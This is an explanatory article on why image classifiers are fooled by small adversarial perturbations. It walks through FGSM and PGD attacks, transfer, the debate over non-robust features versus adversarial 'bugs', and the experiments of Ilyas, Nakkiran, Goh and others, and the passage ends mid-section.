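# Why neural networks misclassify perturbed inputs: sources of adversarial vulnerability beyond patterns in the data and gradient-based attacks

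## Adversarial examples and three separate questions about them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class is unchanged. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small to see, and a neural network then puts it in another class, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported making one from every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random changes are much less effective. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while chosen perturbations with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced it to 0%.

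Researchers still disagree about why this happens, partly because they conflate three different questions about a perturbation. Separating these questions requires some vocabulary.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. A final softmax step turns these scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the prediction. The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

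Training adjusts the network's weights using the derivative of the loss with respect to those weights. The input gradient is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the pixel values, with the weights held fixed. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. If an entry is 4, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04.

Many image networks alternate weighted sums with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, the single unit h(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) outputs zero below x = 0.5 and 2x − 1 above it. Each side of 0.5 is a linear region, a part of input space in which a ReLU network is exactly an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). A deep network has a great many linear regions, joined at boundaries like the one at 0.5, where the slope changes.

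The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For h it is 2. For a ReLU layer it is at most the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and multiplying these factors across all layers gives an upper bound for the network. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found values between 2.75 and 11 for its eight weighted layers. Their product is roughly 790,000. A small enough bound would guarantee that no adversarial example exists near a confidently classified image, but a large bound doesn't show whether one exists, because the network's output may never actually change that fast.

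Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The function x² has gradient 2x, which changes at a constant rate, while h has no curvature inside either region because its gradient changes only at the fold. The same is true of the class scores of a ReLU network, whose gradients change only at the boundaries between linear regions. The cross-entropy loss computed from those scores does curve inside a linear region, because the softmax and the logarithm are nonlinear.

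### The definition, and how large a perturbation may be

Let f be the classifier, x an image of true class y that f classifies correctly, and δ the perturbation. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon,$$

and if the true class of x + δ is still y. Two norms dominate the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number.

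Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A common bound on the L∞ norm of a perturbation is 8/255, about 0.031, which lets each number change by at most eight of the steps in which an 8-bit image file stores brightness. The longest perturbation within this bound changes every number by the full 8/255 and has an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74. This is about 6% of the length of a uniform mid-grey image, which is 27.7.

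A very different change can have almost the same L2 length. Turning one black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, for a length of √3, or about 1.73. That is slightly shorter than the faint change to all 3,072 numbers, but each of the three changes is about 32 times the L∞ bound. A claim that a model is robust "to ε" therefore means little without the norm.

The inequality doesn't require the true class to stay the same, so researchers choose ε small enough to preserve it. What counts as small depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image discards them. For handwritten digits, though, they allowed changes of 0.25, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can easily read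 the altered digits.

### Two procedures that follow the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that they derived from the idea that networks behave almost linearly.

1. Compute the input gradient of the loss at x, using the correct label.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
3. Add ε times these signs to x.

Suppose a model computes the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ and answers "A" when the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.1, so the model answers A. The loss for A rises when x₁ and x₃ fall and when x₂ rises. With ε = 0.05, the attack produces (0.45, 0.35, 0.35), which scores −0.075 and changes the answer. For a linear model like this one, no other perturbation within the L∞ bound raises the loss more. For a deep network, the attack relies on the gradient at x still pointing in the right direction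 a distance ε away, which isn't guaranteed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the allowed bound around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and take a small step of size α along its signs.
3. Project back: reset any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
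4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

FGSM is PGD with a single step from x and α = ε. Under an L2 bound, the projection instead shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only first derivatives would find much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where such attacks rarely land.

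Both procedures as described are untargeted. They increase the loss for the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack picks a particular wrong class and reduces the loss for that class. The original 2013 attack was targeted, but it fixed the outcome and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced it.

### Transfer

A perturbation made for one model often works on another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained digit classifiers of the same design on two disjoint halves of a dataset. Minimal perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the other. Enlarging the perturbations by roughly two thirds raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Transfer rates therefore depend heavily on the perturbation size ε. They also depend on what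 counts as success, since making a second model predict one particular wrong class is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

Transfer also makes it possible to attack a model without access to its gradient. The attacker computes the perturbation on their own model and submits the perturbed input to the target.

### What it contains, why it works, how someone found it

One question about a perturbation that fools a model is whether it adds or removes a pattern that really does predict the label in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on the same task tend to learn the same fragile patterns.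 In a footnote, they expressly leave open that some adversarial examples have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use the term adversarial bug for an example that works without adding or removing any predictive pattern of the data.

A separate question is which property of the model lets the perturbation work. The model might respond almost linearly, so that thousands of tiny changes add up. Or the function it computes might curve sharply near the image, so that a short step crosses into another class. Both explanations are about this function, so they need evidence such as its slope and curvature near the image.

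The last question is whether someone found the perturbation by following the gradient or by a search that used only the model's scores or decisions.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) kept the search method the same and changed what the perturbations contained. He first ran an ordinary targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 within an L∞ bound of 8/255. He then repeated it with an extra loss term, the average loss for the correct class across ten other networks trained on the same task. In this version, each step pushed the attacked network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct one, which should remove any pattern that all the networks had learned from the data. The altered attack still fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, compared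 with 99.6% for the ordinary attack. A newly trained network assigned the chosen class to 52.1% of images with ordinary perturbations and 0.8% of those with altered ones.

A perturbation that fails to transfer may still carry a pattern, so Nakkiran also trained new networks on the perturbed images, labelled with the wrong class that the attack had aimed at. If the perturbations contain real patterns of that class, a network can learn them and use them to classify ordinary photographs. Both sets of perturbations came from gradient steps, but the new network reached 23.7% accuracy on unperturbed test images when trained with ordinary PGD perturbations and only 2.5% when trained with the altered ones, below the 10% expected from guessing.

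Even unaltered PGD finds a mixture of perturbations that use patterns in the data and perturbations that don't. Crawford and colleagues tested each successful perturbation on four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. At ε = 3/255, 39.6% of the perturbations moved the joint output of those four less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. The measure assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same patterns, which the researchers expect to be false for some architectures and datasets. They also regard the two kinds of perturbation as ends of a continuum. These caveats do not easily explain the steep fall with ε, however, because the search procedure was the same throughout and the mixture it found changed with the size of the bound.

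Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) report the reverse case, a data pattern found without any gradient, in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They used two attacks that proceed by random search, the Square attack and the One-pixel attack, and averaged the perturbations for the same photograph over many networks. A single perturbation looks like noise, but the average showed the outline of the photographed object with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the picture weakens the object's own features. The evidence is weaker than for gradient-based attacks, because random search takes a lot of computation and the team ran it on only part of their 200 images and judged the results by eye. In a separate test with one gradient-based attack, people who saw only the averaged perturbation named the object correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with the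 5% expected from guessing among the 20 classes.

The property of the model can also vary while the search method stays fixed. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around examples of both kinds. The adversarial bug sat in a narrow, sharply curved dip, while the loss around the example that used data patterns was about as flat as it was around an unaltered photograph. These are sample plots and show an association. The association is informative because content and curvature could be measured separately. If "bug" simply meant "sharply curved", the association would be true by definition.

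A gradient-based attack finds errors the model already makes, though its name can suggest that the gradient causes them. Once training is over, the weights and the image determine which points within ε of the image the model misclassifies, whether or not anyone searches for them. The attacker's use of the gradient to guide that search therefore does not explain the errors. The size of the input gradient might help explain them, because it measures how sensitive the model is near the image.

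Some defences stop gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples without removing those examples. The defended models have obfuscated gradients, which *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) describes as gradients that give no good directions for finding adversarial examples. PGD then fails, and the model looks robust. *GenAttack* (2018), which presents a gradient-free attack, cites an analysis of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but seven relied on obfuscated gradients. A search that doesn't use gradients is unaffected and can still find the adversarial examples.

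The choice of search method affects which adversarial examples researchers study. Predictive patterns in the data shape the loss during training, so gradient steps tend to move towards those patterns once ε is large enough, as Crawford and colleagues argue. Nakkiran made the same point more bluntly, saying that standard PGD finds features and that bugs are also abundant. PGD perturbations are therefore a biased sample of a model's errors, and the proportion that reflect data patterns cannot be taken as the proportion among all the model's adversarial examples.

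## Perturbations that carry a real pattern of the data

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct answers regardless of which features it used, so it does not discourage reliance on the non-robust features to which Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial vulnerability. On their account, a network that misclassifies a perturbed photograph is working as trained, because it is responding to features that normally indicate the correct label but that the attacker has changed to indicate the wrong one.

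### Useful and robust features

Their definitions cover a task with two classes, whose labels are y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into one number, shifted and scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\geq\;\rho.$$

The left side is the average of the label times the feature over the data distribution D. It is high when f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

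$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\geq\;\gamma.$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum (inf) is the value under the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make such a feature point, on average, to the wrong class.

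Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and each pixel's deviation from its usual brightness is 0.02y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of a single pixel's deviation gives the right class 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 deviations cancels most of the noise. The average is 0.02y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Dividing the average by its overall standard deviation, 0.0224, gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.89. An attacker with an L∞ bound of 8/255, about 0.0314, can shift every pixel by that amount against the label, which shifts the average equally. The feature's robust usefulness is therefore −0.51, and under attack its sign is right only 13% of the time.

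The input could also have one more pixel, equal to 0.3y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. This pixel's usefulness is 0.71, and the same attack lowers it only to 0.63. The pixel is robust, but it predicts the class less accurately than the fragile average (84% against 97.7%). A model trained only for accuracy will use both and rely more on the average.

For linear features such as these, where f(x) is a weighted sum aᵀx divided by its standard deviation, there is a simple formula. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that robust usefulness equals

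$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data. The numerator is the most an attacker can change aᵀx per unit of ε, which under an L∞ bound is the sum of the absolute weights. For the average of 100 pixels, the formula gives 0.89 − 1.40. A linear feature is therefore fragile when the data vary little along it compared with how far an attacker can push it.

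### Training on images that look mislabelled

None of this shows that real photographs contain useful, non-robust features or that networks use them. Ilyas and colleagues tested both claims as follows.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every bird gets the target "cat" and every deer the target "dog".
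3. Perturb each image towards its target with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 length of 0.5.
4. Replace the image's label with the target.
5. Train a new network on the perturbed images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unperturbed test images with their true labels.

To a person, the training set in step 5 looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The new network still classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on shifted ones. Guessing gives 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The chance level is harder to state for Restricted ImageNet because dogs account for 118 of its 203 underlying categories.

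The lower figure for shifted targets is the stronger evidence. The visible object gives almost no information about the label when targets are random, but it is misleading when they are shifted, because a network that learned what birds look like would then call every test bird a cat. The new network's predictions matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations.

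A control experiment generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which had learned to ignore fragile patterns by training on PGD-perturbed images with correct labels. This time the result reversed, and after training on shifted targets, the new network got 5.8% of the true labels right and followed the wrong rule 65.5% of the time. Relabelling alone therefore teaches a network nothing useful about the true classes, and the perturbations have to come from a model that uses the fragile patterns.

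However, the preference for those patterns over the visible object depends on the set-up. When Nakkiran ran the shifted-target version on a smaller network under an L∞ bound, the new network classified 23.7% of clean images correctly and followed the wrong rule on 40.4%. With an L2 bound of 2.5, it followed the fragile patterns slightly more often than the wrong rule, on 33.2% of images compared with 27.3%. In both repeats the network learned something true about clean images from the perturbations, though they no longer dominated what it learned. Crawford and colleagues also report accuracy well above chance for both kinds of target.

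A model can learn a good deal from another model's wrong answers, so the new network might simply be copying the old one's behaviour through the perturbed images. Eric Wallace raised a version of this worry in August 2019, in one of six comments on the work that the online journal *Distill* published with the team's replies. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out copying the weights. They accept that the new network copies the old one's features. But if those fragile features did not predict the class of new photographs, a network that copied them would fail on new photographs too.

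The experiment also gives some support to their account of transfer. They trained five architectures on the shifted-target set, and ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the ones that reached higher accuracy on clean images, as expected if transfer depends on learning the same fragile patterns. Five architectures are a small sample, but the team says that Nakkiran's deliberately non-transferring perturbations, from which a new network learns almost nothing, fall on the same trend line.

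### Filtering the fragile patterns out of a dataset

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should reduce it, even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them with an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated training photograph and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same activations as for x, then gave the result x's label. The new image should contain what that network uses to recognise x, while the rest comes from the unrelated photograph and does not help predict the label.

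They then trained a new network on these images without adversarial training and attacked it on the ordinary test set. For comparison, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network.

| Training method and data | No attack | L2 bound 0.25 | L2 bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images built with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
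| Ordinary training, images built with an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. This counts against any theory that ordinary training makes a network vulnerable regardless of the data. But adversarial training on the original images reached 82.48%, so the filtered dataset preserved only part of the protection. The team attributes the shortfall partly to the difference between filtered and ordinary images, because the same network reached 62.49% on filtered test images.

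Later tests suggest that the filtered dataset provides less robustness than its name implies. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained on such datasets with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Accuracy was 18.93% under an L2 bound of 0.5, not far from the original result, and 12.37% under an L∞ bound of 4/255. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues disagree and attribute the gap to non-robust features that the new network forms from the filtered images. Either way, results from the filtered dataset show that the data affect robustness, but not how much of the vulnerability they account for.

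### What the argument needs

The reasoning from these experiments to an explanation of adversarial examples has five steps.

1. Ordinary training rewards a feature for predicting the label and for nothing else, so a network uses fragile features wherever they help.
2. Photographs contain features that are useful but fragile.
3. A small perturbation cannot, on average, reverse a robust feature. This follows from the definition.
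4. A perturbation that changes the answer must therefore act on something else that the network responds to.
5. That something else is a useful, non-robust feature.

The relabelling experiment directly supports steps 1 and 2. Step 5 may not hold for every perturbation, because a network can also respond to things that are useless for prediction, such as an accident of its random starting weights, and a perturbation can exploit those too. If step 5 holds for some perturbations, then some adversarial examples are patterns of the data. Concluding that all of them are would require step 5 to hold for every perturbation, which the relabelling experiment cannot establish. Test accuracy reflects what the new network learned from the whole training set, so the network could do well even if many individual perturbations carried no pattern.

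The original paper can be read as making the strong claim. Its title denies that adversarial examples are bugs, and in the abstract Ilyas and colleagues write that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of" non-robust features. In the introduction they call vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". The footnote that leaves room for other causes is easy to miss beside these sentences.

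In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues settled on the weak claim that useful non-robust features exist and are "(at least partially) responsible for adversarial vulnerability". They list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. They also disclaim the view that vulnerability comes purely from the dataset, since it may be that only certain architectures learn the fragile patterns. They accept Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, and his toy dataset of black and white images, as real cases of bugs.

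Even under the weak claim, if some adversarial examples come from patterns that help with classification, repairing every defect in the model would not remove those examples. The model would also have to give up, or never learn, some patterns that raise its accuracy. The team calls this practical consequence its main thesis.

### Robust patterns in the random-target set

Step 3 holds only for reversing a robust feature. A small perturbation can still shift one slightly, and in the random-target set that may be enough for a new network to learn from. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with perturbations that can change it by at most 0.1, which is too little to change its sign. Random labels have no correlation with this feature, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards each image's new label creates a small positive correlation.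 A new network could learn this visible distinction between cats and dogs and apply it to clean test images, without using any fragile pattern.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this using the ten features of a robust linear model for CIFAR-10, one per class. He could verify their robustness mathematically because they are linear. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten features. It classified 23.5% of clean test images correctly when the targets were random, but only 6.81% when they were shifted, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

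Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88% and calls it a lower bound on the share that robust features can explain, since nonlinear robust features might explain more. But the 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and his test used CIFAR-10, where the original network reached 63.3%. Guessing alone gives 10%, so robust features can account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. A network could have obtained this accuracy from robust features, but Goh's test does not show whether the original network did. The control with an adversarially trained network suggests that such leakage also occurs in deep networks, because a new network trained on that network's perturbations with random targets still reached 25.2%.

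The team replied that they had designed the shifted-target set with this problem in mind. In that set, each robust feature already correlates strongly with the wrong label, and a change of 0.1 cannot reverse that correlation. Goh agrees that the shifted-target result is better supported and finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy. The 43.7% is therefore the number to cite as evidence that perturbations contain data patterns, since the better-known 63.3% overstates the effect.

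*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to five sets of medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, with an L∞ bound of 4/255. On the tissue slides, the network trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for ordinary training. The same caution applies here, because the experiment used only random targets and some of that accuracy may come from robust features.

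### What counts as a feature

The formal definition of useful, non-robust features covers more than the explanation needs. Goh looked for such features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He found none among the basic linear patterns of the data (the singular vectors, which are the separate directions along which the images vary). The fragile patterns, which consist of fine detail, were also the less useful ones. But he could construct useful, non-robust features in two ways. The first, which is close to what the team had in mind, is to add up many patterns that are individually fragile and nearly useless, as in the example of the 100 pixels.

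The other way is contamination. The robust pixel from the earlier example has a usefulness of 0.71. If we mix it in equal parts with a pixel that is unrelated to the class and has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in the data, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.5 after rescaling. Its robust usefulness is about −1.8, because a change of 0.0314 is more than three standard deviations of the irrelevant pixel. By the definition, the mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, even though its predictive part is robust and its fragility comes from the irrelevant pixel.

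Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition "vacuous". He argues that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features and the definition does not pick out any property of the data. Suppose one pixel is the same mid-grey in every image in a dataset. Adding 1,000 times that pixel's deviation from grey to a robust feature gives a new feature with the same value on every image, because the deviation is always zero. The new feature is non-robust, because an attacker can change its value enormously by altering the pixel slightly.

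Engstrom and colleagues do not address the word "vacuous" in their reply to Nakkiran, but their answer to Goh applies to both constructions. They concede that their framework permits contaminated features and argue that the shifted-target experiment excludes them. An attack on a contaminated feature would alter only its useless part. The robust part would stay paired with the wrong label, so a new network trained on the result would fail on clean images, but the actual network reached 43.7% accuracy on them. The reply works by replacing the definition with a test, in which a perturbation carries a real pattern if a new network can learn the pattern from perturbed images and use it on clean ones. Goh considers it an open problem to find a definition that separates the two constructions.

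### Patterns that only some training methods pick up

Such a test depends on how the new network learns, and Li and colleagues base their objection on this. They argue that a really informative pattern should help under many training methods, not only when a network learns from labels. They compared supervised learning with three methods that use no labels during their main training. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and tested it on ordinary images.

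They ran this on the datasets built by matching hidden-layer responses and divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, although supervised learning on the non-robust images still achieved 0.645. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", comparable to a meaningless mark planted in one class's training images.

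That comparison goes too far. The fragile patterns predict the class of ordinary test images, which a planted mark does not. The low ratios also have a simpler explanation. An image in the non-robust dataset looks like one photograph and has the label of another. Training without labels rewards a network for representing the visible object, which is irrelevant in this dataset, and not for preserving the faint pattern that goes with the label. The ratios may therefore measure what each method retains more than what the images contain. Li and colleagues also did not test the relabelled sets, which provide the best evidence for data patterns.

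They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. So models that learn in similar ways may well pick up the same fragile patterns, but sharing a dataset does not guarantee it.

The patterns also depend on how the images were collected. Mouton and colleagues tested their tissue-slide networks on images with blur, noise, compression and similar corruptions. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. They attribute the steeper fall to the ordinary network's use of non-robust features. The networks trained on those features alone did only marginally better than chance on most of the corrupted sets.

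## Perturbations that carry no pattern of the data

The relabelling experiments do not rule out adversarial bugs, examples whose perturbations carry no pattern of the data. Crawford and colleagues think these are blind spots of a particular set of trained weights. If so, a network retrained from different starting weights should have different blind spots, and both ways of studying bugs rely on this.

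### Building a bug on purpose

An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane probably makes the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Any network trained on the same photographs will have learned that blue goes with aeroplanes. To keep such shared patterns out of his perturbations, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 from fresh random weights. All were ResNet18s, the same design as the network under attack. His attack then minimised

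$$L(f,\,x',\,t)\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x',\,y),$$

where x′ is the perturbed image, t the target class, y the true class, f the attacked network and f₁ to f₁₀ the extra ones. The first term falls as f becomes surer of "aeroplane", and the second rises when the other ten begin to doubt "dog". While the ten are confident, the second term and its gradient are close to zero, and the attack behaves like ordinary PGD. Once the added blue makes them waver, the second term pushes the blue back out. Changes that affect only f remain.

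Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not among the ten and repeated the shifted-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

| Bound and attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Retrained network: true labels | Retrained network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞ 8/255, altered attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
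| L2 2.5, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 2.5, altered attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A perturbation optimised against ten networks could leave those ten unaffected and still fool an eleventh, but this almost never happened. The retraining result is less conclusive than it looks, because the visible object in a shifted set predicts the label perfectly, so a network could learn that rule without using a faint pattern. Crawford and colleagues addressed this by repeating the experiment with random targets, where the visible object does not help predict the label. A new network trained with ordinary perturbations classified 62.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 11.3% for one trained with the altered perturbations and 10% for guessing.

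The second term rewards any change that makes the ten networks more confident in the true class, so the altered perturbations may strengthen dog patterns while exploiting a quirk of f. The experiments therefore show that these perturbations carry no usable pattern of the target class, which is a slightly weaker claim than that they carry no pattern at all. Nakkiran reports that a variant of the attack, which subtracts the ten networks' average gradient towards the target, works well for small ε, but that the loss above is easier to optimise for larger ε.

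### Bugs from memorised noise

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A rule that classifies images by average brightness withstands any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9, because every pixel of a white image is at least 0.9.

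He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. He argues that a network can fit a mislabelled white image only by separating it from other white images that differ in faint noise. Its output has to change from one class to the other over a tiny distance, which requires a high Lipschitz constant. A network that he stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the noise, was robust.

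Engstrom and colleagues add that ordinary networks do not become vulnerable on this dataset without label noise or overfitting. The vulnerability here comes from how the network fitted its sample. However, a tenth of the labels are wrong by design, so the example can't show how much of the vulnerability on real photographs has the same origin.

### Measuring how many bugs an ordinary attack finds

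To find out how often ordinary PGD produces bugs, Crawford and colleagues score each successful perturbation by its effect on other networks.

1. Attack a network with 100 steps of targeted PGD and keep the perturbations that change its answer.
2. Train four more networks with the same design and method but different random starting weights.
3. Give these four the original image and the perturbed one, and average their outputs for each.
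4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages.
5. Divide it by the average distance between unaltered images of the original class and unaltered images of the wrong class.

In symbols, with f̃ for the average output of the four networks, the score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}},$$

where ρ is the average distance from step 5. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two lists of probabilities. It measures how far each list diverges from their midpoint, averages the two divergences and takes the square root. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap. The division in step 5 is necessary because a confident network produces larger distances between any two classes than a hesitant one. A score of 1 means that the four networks react as strongly as they would to a real change of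 class, and a score near 0 that they hardly react.

Suppose the four networks assign 99% probability to the correct label for real images of cats and dogs, so that ρ is 0.96. A perturbation that lowers their confidence in "cat" from 99% to 97% scores about 0.06. One that makes them assign 50% each to "cat" and "dog" scores about 0.55. A cut-off of 0.05 is therefore strict, and many perturbations that score above it would still fail to fool the other networks.

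The table gives the results for ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network had trained on perturbations of up to 8/255.

| ε | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | – | – |
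| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |

These are shares of successful attacks, so the number of bugs also depends on how many attacks succeeded. The ordinary network classified 94.1% of unperturbed images correctly, so at 1/255 the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one on about 28% of all test images. Half of those perturbations were bugs, so the attack produced bugs for about 14% of the test set. By the same calculation, that share was roughly 29% at 3/255, 10% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255.

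The bugs still exist at larger ε, because any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. PGD finds fewer of them because the larger bound lets it reverse a data pattern instead. Nakkiran's altered attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255, on a smaller network, so bugs are plentiful at the bound where ordinary PGD returns almost none.

Adversarial training shifts the pattern to larger perturbations. At 5/255, bugs account for about 3% of the test set for the adversarially trained network and about 10% for the ordinary one. At 16/255, the adversarially trained network's share rises to about 13%. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as encouraging robust features, and these counts support that conclusion for small perturbations.

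On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the ordinary network's share of low scores also fell as ε grew, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

### Small random changes undo constructed bugs

Training applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to each photograph, which makes networks more likely to use patterns that survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues therefore expected that perturbations that use patterns in the data would survive them too. They made two sets of adversarial examples at 16/255, one with ordinary PGD and one with Nakkiran's extra loss term, and applied the same kinds of changes to both.

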